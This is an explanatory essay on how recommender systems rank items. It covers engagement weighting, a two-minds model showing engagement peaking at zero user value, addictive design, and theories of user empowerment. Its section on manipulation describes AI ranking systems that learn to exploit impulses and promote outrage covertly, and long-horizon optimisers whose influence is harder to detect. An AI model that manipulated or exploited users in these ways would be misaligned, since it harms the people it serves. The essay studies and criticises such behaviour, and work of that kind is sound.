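# Recommender systems that empower or transform their users instead of exploiting them

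## How recommenders work, and three ways they can affect a user

A recommender is software that selects a few items out of many for a person and orders them. Recommenders pick the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube, the songs in a Spotify playlist and the products on an Amazon home page. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can offer items without a query. That makes it useful for things people could not have asked for, such as news of an event they have not heard about or a band they do not know.

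A recommender also gives the company that runs it a good deal of influence, because people choose from the few items they see. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their own feeds, a figure that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Users were unlikely to see posts ranked near the bottom. Behavioural economists use the term choice architecture for the order, framing and default settings of a set of options, all of which affect what people choose. A recommender produces a new choice architecture for each person at each visit, whereas a shop has the same one for all its customers.

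### From many items to a short list

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic design that most large recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough method then cuts the remaining items, possibly billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. Slower, more accurate models score these candidates, and the system sorts the candidates by score. Many systems then compare the top items with each other so that the user does not get ten videos on one topic.

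Facebook's feed starts from posts by the user's friends, groups and followed pages, and a lightweight model picks about 500 of them for full scoring, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026). X also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, chosen because they resemble posts the user has liked. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the platform's published code backwards from the finished timeline and found that it gathers about 1,700 posts per request from these accounts and followed ones combined.

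Scoring starts with predicting the user's behavior. Facebook's models estimate, among many other things, how likely the user is to scroll past a post, open it in full screen, or click a link that leads off the site, and how long they would then stay away. The inputs include the number of seconds the user spent on status updates in the past 14 days and the number of times they scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past week.

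The system then has to turn many predictions into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the weight the company attaches to that response. In the code that X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so a given chance of a reply counted 27 times as much as the same chance of a like. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a reply was down to 5, ten times the weight of a like. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the predictions and the weights are different kinds of quantity. The company can check its predictions against what users do, but the weights are its judgment of what each response is worth. Click data can't determine whether a reply is worth 27 likes or ten unless someone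 first decides what the feed is for.

The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, though people often assume they multiply the number of likes a post has already collected. In X's 2026 code, a report (a complaint to the moderators) has a weight of −234, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the release, and a false claim went round that one report cancels 468 likes. The weight is so large because reports are rare. If the model gives a user a one-in-ten chance of liking a post, that adds 0.05 to the score. A one-in-5,000 chance that the same user will report it subtracts about 0.047, nearly cancelling the gain.

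The system uses what the user does next to make later predictions. Someone who watches a cooking video to the end will probably see more cooking. But much is missing from the data, because the system records responses only to what it has shown. If someone would have loved Portuguese folk music but never came across any, the data doesn't show it. Some companies therefore set aside a few recommendations for experiment. The same blogger found a rule in X's code that can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place in the ranking.

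Clicks, watch time, likes and return visits are collectively called engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the ordinary course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Narayanan explains that it became the standard target because it provides feedback on every post within seconds. A company may want advertising revenue, or contented users who come back next year, but neither goal helps software decide which of 500 posts to put first.

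The behaviour a company chooses to count matters a great deal. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread across the site. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, under which a click that the viewer regrets after ten seconds counts for almost nothing. Netflix began with ratings instead. In 2006 it offered a million-dollar prize for better predictions of how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. A star rating is a stated preference, which a person reports when asked, while watch time gives a revealed preference, which an observer infers from behaviour.

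### Three videos, two sets of weights

The two sorts of preference can conflict, and the weights then determine what the user sees. Suppose a video service is ranking a compilation about a celebrity feud, a comedy sketch and a guitar lesson for one viewer. For each video, its models predict the expected watch time in minutes and the probability that the viewer, if asked afterwards, would call the video worth their time. The expected watch time accounts for the chance that the viewer never clicks, so a 60% chance of a click and 20 minutes of viewing after it give the feud compilation 12 expected minutes. Each video's score is its expected minutes plus the probability of a favourable answer multiplied by a survey weight.

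| Video | Expected minutes | Chance of "worth my time" | Score, survey weight 2 | Score, survey weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity feud | 12 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 16 |
| Comedy sketch | 8 | 0.5 | 9 | 18 |
| Guitar lesson | 5 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 21 |

The survey weight is the number of minutes of viewing that the company would give up for a guaranteed "yes, that was worth my time". With a weight of 2, the feud ranks first and the guitar lesson last. Raising the weight to 20 reverses the order, even though the viewer and every prediction about them are the same in both columns. The guitar lesson takes first place once the weight passes about 11.7 minutes, and the feud drops to last at about 13.3.

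Real services have both kinds of data. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks them to rate earlier recommendations. Only a tiny share of users see such a question, so companies train a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded. Stray and colleagues regard this as a promising way to bring recommenders closer to human values, but warn that the predictions are only proxies, which a company has to keep checking against new answers. The answers themselves are also flawed, since the wording of a question sways people and many give the reply that makes them look good, so a viewer may feel obliged to praise the guitar lesson.

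The reversal also happens in practice. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter's ranking, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Ranking by stated preference would have shown them fewer angry and partisan posts, but it might also have reinforced echo chambers, so changing the weights can reduce one problem while worsening another.

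### The same job in conversation

An AI assistant follows much the same steps when someone asks it which option to choose. Say someone wants a first guitar for under $300. The assistant gathers candidates from its training data or a web search, compares them with what the person has mentioned (small hands, thin walls, a liking for folk songs), and replies with two or three models, usually naming a favourite. If the person says the favourite is ugly, the assistant changes the list. The person never sees the guitars the assistant left out, just as the Instagram user never saw the other 70% of the feed.

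An assistant's weighting of price against tone is harder to inspect than a feed's weighting, because it comes from the model's training, the provider's instructions and the wording of the request rather than from numbers set in code. But a person can tell an assistant their aim and ask for reasons, while a feed mostly has to infer the aim from scrolling. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls AI systems that help people choose among options "choice engines", and they can advise on pensions and medical treatment as well as guitars.

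Feeds and assistants are also becoming less technically distinct. Bekavac and Mayer found that X had built its own language model, Grok, into the moderation, labelling and ranking of posts. They also quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying on the company's fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call that Meta was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising.

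### Self-help or exploitation

Michael Schrage, a researcher at MIT's business school who wrote the book *Recommendation Engines* (2020), makes an unusually hopeful case for recommenders. Schrage's essay for LSE Business Review, which draws on the book, places them in the tradition of Samuel Smiles, the Victorian author of *Self-Help*, who held that people build their character through everyday choices. Schrage argues that people are largely the choices they make, and that recommenders increasingly supply the options. The suggestions a person takes or ignores reveal something about who they are and who they would like to be, so in Schrage's view a good recommender can help people understand and improve themselves, an effect Schrage calls "augmented introspection". In *Q&A with Michael Schrage* (2020), an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Schrage goes further and says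 the technology "literally changes what we want".

Schrage does not assume that the change will be for the better. The engineers who build recommenders borrow from research on choice architecture and learn which framings and defaults people accept or resist. Schrage asks whether the next generation of systems will "discover and exploit user insecurities or identify and reinforce customer strengths", and whether digital prompts will build character or breed dependence. By Schrage's standard, a recommender has integrity when it increases people's agency and choice measurably, which is a demanding requirement. Stray and colleagues distinguish control, meaning a user's say over the recommender itself, from agency, meaning control over the rest of their life, as when a recommender leads someone to a course or a job.

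Schrage's question turns on a few terms, and a music service can illustrate them all.

Exploitation means profiting from a user's weakness or ignorance at the user's expense. For example, a listener who sleeps badly tends to keep a music app running when each song plays into the next without a pause. The service's models detect this and queue tracks that keep the listener on the app until two in the morning, with an advertisement every fifteen minutes. The company earns more from the extra advertisements, and the listener is tired at work the next day.

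Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. A service manipulates its customers if it shows a countdown clock beside a "last chance" subscription offer that will be back tomorrow. Manipulation often serves exploitation, but either can occur without the other. A fitness app might use exaggerated warnings to frighten people into walking more for their own good. A company might exploit a customer without tricking them, by charging them for an expensive plan because they have never heard of the cheap one.

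Empowering a person means strengthening their ability to form, pursue and revise their own aims. If our listener decides to learn the bass, the service can find recordings with clear bass lines at the right difficulty, explain each choice, and accept corrections. This gives them options they could hardly have found alone. Theories of empowerment differ over how much weight to give to a person's options, skills and control over the system.

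Transformation is a lasting change in what a person values or who they are, and it goes beyond satisfying a present want. For example, a hip-hop fan thinks jazz is noise. A music service plays them the old records that their favourite producers sampled, then others by the same musicians. A year later they go to jazz concerts and hear their old favourites differently. Nobody could have predicted this from their stated preferences. One question in theories of transformation is whose approval would make such a change acceptable, that of the earlier listener, who disliked jazz, or the later one, who loves it. Preference shift is a broader term for any change in what a user wants that is caused by what the system showed them. These changes are often smaller than transformation, as when a user's taste narrows after months of similar songs.

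A single service can exploit, empower and transform its users, even with one playlist. Suppose the company steered the hip-hop fan towards jazz because jazz recordings cost it less in royalties. The fan's tastes have permanently changed, and their range of options has grown. If the company also buried new hip-hop releases the fan would have wanted, without telling them, it has profited from their ignorance as well.

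Schrage's optimism therefore needs testing. In *The Transformational Power of Recommendation*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Schrage says that recommendation is about better options and "not obedience or compliance". The article also promotes recommendations to managers as a way to profitably reshape human behaviour, and its leading examples are the commercial successes of Alibaba, Amazon, Netflix and Spotify. Commercial success doesn't show whether a recommender gives its users better options or just makes them comply. The sleepless listener, the bass student and the convert to jazz all log more hours, so a score based on hours would count all three as successes.

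More direct evidence from X suggests that a recommender does not simply mirror its users' values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 randomly selected users about 19 basic personal values, such as humility and hedonism. They compared the answers with the posts in each user's two feeds, one of followed accounts and one selected by the algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The users' behaviour had revealed what provoked them, but Smiles meant a different kind of self-knowledge.

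Recommenders can also change users in lasting ways. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues found in an experiment that X's algorithm shifted users' political attitudes, and that switching people back to a chronological feed did little to undo the effect (summarised in Nature Asia, 2026). This supports Schrage's claim that recommenders change what people want, but it gives no reason to think those people would welcome the change. Both studies concern a feed that ranks mainly by predicted engagement, so they don't show what a recommender with a different target might do.

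## How ranking by engagement comes to exploit users

A feed that ranks by predicted engagement can exploit people even if nobody at the company intends it to. It needs only a target that rewards impulsive behaviour and enough data to find out what triggers that behaviour.

Suppose a woman opens a short-video app most evenings to look for recipes. One night it shows her a clip of a car crash. She finds it hard to look away and watches it twice, then wishes she hadn't. The app records 24 seconds of viewing for a 12-second clip, more than she gave any recipe. When the company next updates its model, the predicted watch time for crash videos goes up, both for her and for people with similar histories. The next evening she gets three of them and watches those too, which confirms the prediction. Meanwhile, the company's engineers run an A/B test, showing two groups of users different versions of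 the ranking, and release the version that produces more minutes per user to everybody. The woman now spends longer on the app and finds fewer recipes, but the engineers have never looked at her feed, and their data doesn't record whether users regret what they watch.

### A user with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this process mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They begin with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, which the host then refills. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl. The model assumes that the platform, like the host, is only trying to please, so things go wrong because it treats what people do as proof of what they want, not because it is greedy.

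The user in the model has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2". If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Only when it doesn't appeal can the reflective side decide whether to leave. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it knows roughly how the visit will go. Four numbers describe the situation:

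- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side, for as long as that side is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive side. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

A visit then has two phases. During the first, the reflective side gets something out of watching. This phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. During the second, the reflective side has had enough but the impulsive side carries on, for p/(1−p) further items on average. Each of these costs the user W, since she gets nothing from it and gives up the alternative. Adding the phases gives the expected number of items watched, T, and the expected value of the visit to the user, S:

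T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If S would be negative, the user stays away and T is zero.

Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8 for the woman with the recipes. She wants five videos per visit, each worth 2 more to her than the alternative, so a visit with no impulsive watching is worth 10. Now suppose the company changes its selection so that only moreishness rises.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched per visit | Videos she wanted | Value of the visit to her |
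|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 5 | 0 (she no longer visits) |

Engagement peaks at 15 videos, when p is about 0.91 and the visit has zero value to her. If moreishness increases any further, she quits. The company would see engagement rise with every change until a devoted user abruptly deleted the app, which people call going cold turkey. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that engagement always peaks at zero value when only moreishness changes.

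Moreishness is not always bad for the user, because gripping videos are often better videos. Suppose the value of each item rises from 3 towards 4 as moreishness goes from 0 towards 1. The woman's visit is then worth the most, about 11.5, when p is about 0.55 and she watches six videos. Ranking by engagement helps her up to that point. After that, engagement keeps rising to nearly 20 videos while the value of the visit falls to zero, and the company can't tell from the viewing figures when the value starts to fall.

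Engagement can also be a misleading measure even when users don't watch impulsively, if the feed serves items that hold their interest for longer but are each worth less to them. A person who wants to tune a guitar might watch a six-part series when one short video would have been enough.

### Why more viewing data does not help

Collecting more data removes random error, but it doesn't correct errors like these, because the records don't show how much a visit is worth to the user. Suppose the woman's app, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, is compared with a second app where p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, so that its videos are less moreish and stay interesting for longer. The average visit is 14 videos on both apps, and the whole spread of short and long visits is identical, because p and q play the same part in determining how long a visit lasts. Yet a visit is worth 1 to the user on the first app and 16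 on the second.

An A/B test on session length has the same weakness, because it compares only total viewing times. Even if an independent programmer wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed on the woman's behalf, it would have to favour whatever held her longest if it used only her activity records. Public statistics are ambiguous in the same way. TikTok's users spend an average of 137 minutes a day on the app, up from 27 in 2019, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). That increase could have come from better videos or from videos that are harder to stop watching.

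Other kinds of data can separate the two. The company could ask people how long they had meant to stay. If a user wanted five videos and watched 14, that would show the feed had kept them longer than they intended. The company could also check whether long sessions go along with a falling number of visitors, or survey people after visits of different lengths. The woman's answers would become more positive as her visits got moderately longer and then more negative for very long ones, which Kleinberg and colleagues read as a sign of content that is valuable but also highly moreish. Because survey answers are scarce, they suggest using them to find out where engagement is a reliable guide, and ranking by engagement there.

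The model is theoretical and was not fitted to data from a real platform. It generously assumes that the videos don't change the user's tastes and that she correctly predicts how much a visit will benefit her. She therefore never keeps returning to a feed that leaves her worse off, although someone who underestimated the feed's pull might well do that. The model also treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, which is disputable. Someone may believe on reflection that they should watch only documentaries, and still be no worse off after an evening of comedy.

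### Feedback and other people

The model takes moreishness as given. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) offers a reason why ranking systems would drift towards it. Lerman defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between what these systems do well, predicting observable behaviour, and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. The misalignment is "functional" because the software is working as its designers intended.

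According to Lerman, a model can predict quick emotional reactions more easily than considered judgments because they come sooner, happen more often and vary less from person to person. Our viewer reacts to a car crash much as anyone else would, while her reasons for wanting a particular recipe are her own. People also rely on quick reactions when they face too much information, as they do in an endless feed.

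Feedback then enlarges the bias, since each reaction affects what the feed shows next. Lerman's clearest example is MusicLab, an experiment in which people listened to songs that were by unknown artists and ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that got an early lead were more visible and so gained more downloads. A few songs dominated, but which ones varied widely between groups that had started under identical conditions. A song's quality, as judged by a control group, was a poor guide to its success.

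The millions of users who post also adapt. They notice that anger at the other political side gets a response, so they write more of it. Lerman argues that the same mechanism links political hostility to poor mental health among adolescents. Pictures of idealised bodies provoke comparison and envy. Envy holds attention, so the feed shows more of these pictures.

This framework is argued rather than tested by experiment, and some parts have better support than others. MusicLab is good evidence for the feedback loop, but its rankings were not personalised, and it did not test whether ranking favours impulse over judgment. Lerman reports that meta-analyses consistently link heavier use of digital platforms to worse mental health, though researchers still debate whether one causes the other. Unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time on their phones. To show that hostility and distress have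 a common origin, someone would need to change what a feed optimises for and find that both fell.

### Addictive design

The interface also affects how easily an impulse turns into another ten minutes of use. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, examined this in *Addictive online design* (November 2026), a report for policymakers. The report links design features to a business model that rewards companies for capturing attention, and it examines the psychological mechanisms that make the features effective. It treats problematic use and damage to wellbeing as possible results, and it covers gaps and debates in the research.

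A team at the Institute for Advanced Studies (IHS) in Vienna reviewed 270 scientific sources and identified 29 such features, which it grouped under nine "logics", according to IHS's *ADDICT Study Examines Addictive Design Strategies on Social Media*. The team built a traffic-light system from these features so that authorities can rate platforms.

The best-known mechanism is unpredictable reward. *A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours* (Flayelle, Brevers and colleagues, 2023) explains it with video games. A player may get a coin for every enemy killed and a rare item after an unpredictable number of kills. Both schedules make people repeat the action at a high rate, and together they ensure that some reward is always close. In Euronews' *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm* (2026), Natasha Schüll, a media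 scholar at New York University, likens social media to slot machines for the same reason. Most posts in a feed are dull, but the next one might be very funny.

Likes add a social reward. Christian Montag, a brain scientist at the University of Macau, told Euronews that a like feels good, so people post again to repeat the feeling, and a habit can form. Short videos shorten the wait between rewards. Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have stopped. Autoplay makes continuing the default, so in terms of the model, a viewer keeps watching unless the reflective side steps in.

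Some people are easier to hook than others. Flayelle and her co-authors list traits and circumstances that may contribute to problematic use, such as difficulty delaying rewards, weak impulse control, loneliness, and a habit of going online to escape a bad mood. They say the harm falls on a subgroup of vulnerable users. Wiesböck, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a World Health Organization survey in Europe in which 11% of adolescents reported problematic social media use in 2022.

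It is much less certain how much of this the design features cause. The studies of games that Flayelle and her co-authors reviewed mainly compare different people at a single time, so they can't show whether a feature started anyone's problem. For example, players of massively multiplayer online games have more symptoms of problem gaming than players of other games, but they also have more depression and social anxiety, so these games may attract people who were already vulnerable. Gamblers are more likely to develop harmful habits online than offline, which suggests that the medium matters, but vulnerable people may also be more likely to choose online gambling. The psychology of reward makes a causal effect plausible, but the studies don't yet show how large the effect of any one feature is.

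### When it counts as manipulation

Whether any of this is manipulation depends on the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that manipulate people even though no designer planned it, and divides the concept into incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. An analyst can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the system's choices through the user's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to influence that state of mind, which may include changing what the user wants. A system with this incentive won't necessarily manipulate users, because with too little data or training it may never learn how.

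Intent is harder to identify in software. Carroll and his co-authors say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, though this implies nothing about its moral status. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that leaves it out is too broad, because it would include a feed that upset someone once through a random experiment.

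Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and his co-authors think that manipulation probably requires it. They would classify influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person agrees to it and as coercion if not. This leaves open what a person has to know. Most people know that an algorithm orders their feed, far fewer know what it optimises, and hardly anyone knows why a given post appears where it does.

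Judging whether a recommender harms its users requires a comparison. On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. For a recommender, the alternative could be a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all, and the answer depends on which is chosen. People must also decide which changes in beliefs and tastes are bad, and they won't agree on political subjects.

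Autoplay does badly on some of these tests and well on others. If the company's target is watch time, it has an obvious incentive to use autoplay. But autoplay itself is a fixed rule that starts the next video when one ends, so any intent belongs to the people who introduced it, or possibly to the model that picks the next video. The feature isn't hidden, since viewers can see the next video start, though they may not know that the company keeps it because it lengthens sessions. The harm depends on the viewer and the video. Autoplay is useful to someone whose hands are covered in dough, but it can keep someone up who meant to be asleep an hour ago.

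For the person who should be asleep, autoplay seems better described as open exploitation than as coercion. The scheme above would class it as coercion because the person knows about autoplay and doesn't want it. But Carroll and his co-authors also cite a definition on which coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option, and this person can press stop. A definition by Monge Roffarello and De Russis, which *Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs* adopts, comes close to open exploitation because it doesn't require secrecy. They define an attention-capture pattern as a design that exploits psychological vulnerabilities to maximise use "against the person's will", and they include never-ending autoplay among their 11 types. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the European Commission made a similar complaint about TikTok's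 infinite scroll, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings categorically false.

There is a stronger case for calling outrage ranking manipulation, mainly because it is less visible. A reader knows that a post has made her angry, but she probably doesn't know that the feed moved it up because posts like it get more replies, and she may take its position as a sign that the matter is important. The incentive to promote such posts operates within a single ranking decision. Carroll and colleagues find it plausible that recommenders have learned to recognise and promote posts that provoke anger, although they allow that supply and demand and the structure of social networks also help anger spread. Companies have had to add rules that push angry posts and clickbait down, and Carroll and colleagues count this as some evidence that real systems had learned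 to favour such posts.

The case against outrage ranking is weakest on intent, because a model that predicts replies to one post is not trained to make the reader angrier next month. A different training method could change that. Carroll and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that YouTube, Meta and other companies seemed to be considering systems that optimise results over long periods, partly to reduce clickbait. Such a system would be better able to find a sequence of posts that improves results later, and its influence would be harder to detect. Engineers might also create a long-term strategy by accident if they keep retraining and adjusting a short-term model according to what raises profits.

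It is unclear how much harm ranking systems do by promoting outrage. The audit of Twitter's ranking suggests that many readers would rather see fewer angry posts. But an angry post about a real injustice can inform people and move them to act, and they might later be glad they saw it.

Much of the disagreement is about whose intent counts. Carroll and his co-authors quote one definition that requires a manipulator to influence people intentionally and covertly by exploiting their vulnerabilities. A model that only predicts replies does not meet it. They also cite Baron's view that a manipulator need only intend some result and be reckless about how to get it. A company that releases whichever version lengthens sessions, without finding out why it does, fits this account well. Manipulation is difficult to prove from outside because researchers rarely get access to the models, and a company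 that demonstrated it in its own product would be publishing evidence against itself. Carroll and his co-authors conclude that precautions are probably warranted anyway.

### Enjoyment, and who is harmed

Many people object that engagement is mostly a sign of enjoyment. The European Commission has recently proposed two laws that use the term "addictive design", a first for EU legislation according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The technology think tank ITIF (2026) responded that the category is made up. Its head of European tech policy, Patrick Grady, said that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission had confused addiction with attention and engagement. He argued that if a feature is addictive because it leads to "excessive" use, then books and television might be too.

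Grady is right about the diagnosis. Flayelle and her co-authors report that gaming and gambling are the only online behaviours that the World Health Organization's classification of diseases recognises as addictive disorders. Even for gaming, a diagnosis requires impaired control, along with distress or serious disruption of daily life, and long hours alone don't establish these. But exploitation doesn't depend on addiction. In the two-minds model, the woman with the recipes watches nine more videos than she wanted, though she has no disorder and nobody's body or brain changes. The model also accounts for books. It values time by what the person thinks it was worth, so a reader who stays up until three with a novel and is happy to have done so has lost nothing. Grady's complaint does apply to any rule that counts hours without considering what people thought they were worth.

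The model also supports part of the objection. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement serves users nearly as well as possible if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.1, each item's value is within 0.1 of 3, and the best possible feed would give a user five items worth about 10 in total. By their formula, the feed with the highest engagement is then worth at most 1.3 less to that user. A library of guitar lessons might meet those conditions, but a feed that mixes lessons with car crashes and celebrity feuds doesn't. The experiments they cite also give some reason to doubt that engagement simply measures enjoyment. When researchers got people to stop using social media, the participants did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier.

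Effects vary a good deal between people. People with ADHD find it especially hard to break away from short-video platforms, according to research at Graz University of Technology reported by the science news service idw in *Short-Video Algorithms as a Digital Trap for People with ADHD* (2026). A study of all users could therefore show a small average effect even if a minority suffered badly. Personalisation can make things worse for that minority, because the feed adapts to each person's reactions. Lerman cites evidence that short-video platforms show more extreme dieting content to users at risk of eating disorders. The software can do this without information about the illness, because a history of watching such videos is enough to predict that the person will watch another.

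## What it means to empower a user, and how to measure it

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that it is a mistake to justify recommenders morally by saying they are good for people because they satisfy people's preferences. Most recommender researchers imply this justification when they describe a system as estimating a user's preferences and then using them to pick good items. Finding out what people want and recommending it is also the obvious remedy if engagement is a poor guide to what they want.

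A person's choices are evidence of their welfare only if the choices show what they prefer and getting what they prefer makes them better off. According to Khosrowi and Beck, recommender research has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and researchers tend to refer loosely to old economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted.

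*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives a good example of how the first step can fail. Someone scrolling through a feed skips one video and stops on another for twelve seconds. The log entry is the same for at least six possible explanations. They may enjoy such videos and want more. They may have stopped only because the video was eye-catching, and have no preference between the two, or prefer the one they skipped, or think both a waste of time and want something else. They may have hated every second, or put the phone down because their spouse was talking to them.

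The second step fails when a preference is based on a mistake. *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design* (Sgarro and Ramachandran, 2025) mentions people who come to believe false medical claims online and damage their health. These people do prefer the videos that mislead them. The paper adds that companies help form the preferences they claim to serve. A company can't justify a feed by citing users' taste for car crashes if the feed created that taste.

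One modest response is to keep welfare as the target but act on it only when the evidence is good. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes this for systems that suggest places to go. If a suggestion might well leave the user worse off, the system should withhold it and let them choose, or suggest something safer. But the system still has to estimate how much a suggestion would benefit the user, so its designers need the theory of welfare that Khosrowi and Beck think is missing.

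A designer who wants to empower users tries to strengthen their ability to work out which items are good for them and act on that judgment, rather than making the judgment for them. Several theories describe what this ability consists of, and they lead to different designs.

### Authenticity

Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, argues that recommenders affect people's capacity to be their authentic selves. Brown treats authenticity as having many dimensions and examines two of them, volitional alignment and self-understanding.

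Volitional alignment comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A first-order desire is a desire for something, such as a cigarette or the next video. A second-order desire is a kind of meta-preference, a desire about one's desires. For example, a smoker may wish not to want the cigarette. People's wills are aligned when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire.

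Many phone users seem to be in a similar position. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set screen-time limits that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is strong evidence that people want to use their phones less than they do, though it doesn't separate the effect of recommendations from that of everything else on a phone.

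Brown goes further, arguing that recommenders cause misalignment by design because they learn from signals such as watch time that barely count as decisions. That conclusion depends on how often people's impulses differ from their considered wishes, which Brown doesn't estimate. The two can match, as when a jazz fan plays jazz all evening.

The other condition is self-understanding, because people can't follow their second-order desires without knowing what they are. Brown thinks people learn this largely from others. A mother might ask a son who wants to be an oncologist how he would feel about breaking bad news several times a month. Recommenders can prompt similar reflection. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic".

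The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to "listening to algorithms" about one's own mind. Doyle imagines someone who says they are angry on the basis of a wristband's analysis of their voice, and argues that this person has handed over a job that only they can do. Brown replies that House did that job herself, because she took the recommendations as raising a question and then answered it.

A harder problem is that people may misread the recommendations. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, so she sees less of her relatives. But the feed may have shown her these posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Brown argues that an explanation such as "people like you watched this" would help her only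 if it also stated whether those people were like her in behaviour or in location, and how much each factor counted. For the most complex models, engineers don't yet know how to produce such explanations.

The two conditions can also conflict. If House had controlled her feeds completely, she would probably never have asked for sapphic music. Brown suggests a service could show users the patterns it finds and ask whether they want more of the same, so they gain control but can still be surprised.

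A deeper difficulty is that second-order desires aren't always a person's own in any admirable sense. Someone brought up to be ashamed of same-sex attraction may sincerely wish not to feel it. A feed that removed every gay character would fit that wish, so it would improve volitional alignment but worsen self-understanding. The loss of self-understanding gives Brown a reason to object to the feed, but there is no rule for deciding which condition should take priority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, also puts alignment with a person's own values at the centre of empowerment, so the same question arises about where those values came from.

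### Capability

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge how well people's lives are going by their capabilities, meaning what they have a real opportunity to do or be. Sen's standard example compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Neither eats, but the person who is fasting could. Recommender logs similarly record what people did but not what else they could have done. Two people who scroll through the same videos all evening look the same in the logs, even if one turned down a dinner invitation and the other had nobody to call.

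People also differ in what they can do with the same resource. A free video guitar lesson is an opportunity for someone who owns a guitar and has an hour to spare, but it may not be one for someone who works two jobs.

Ramachandran and Sgarro (2025), in *The capability approach and a critique of the design of digital spaces*, use Sen's ideas to criticise technology companies for equating welfare with the satisfaction of revealed preferences. In their essay on the same theme, they also reject the usual alternative of asking people how satisfied they are. Someone with low vision or a poor internet connection may have got used to it and report the same satisfaction as someone without these disadvantages. An agreeable person may give high marks to anything. This is a problem for Facebook's "worth my time" surveys. If blind users have learned to expect little from video sites, their answers won't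 show that a site could easily have described its videos aloud.

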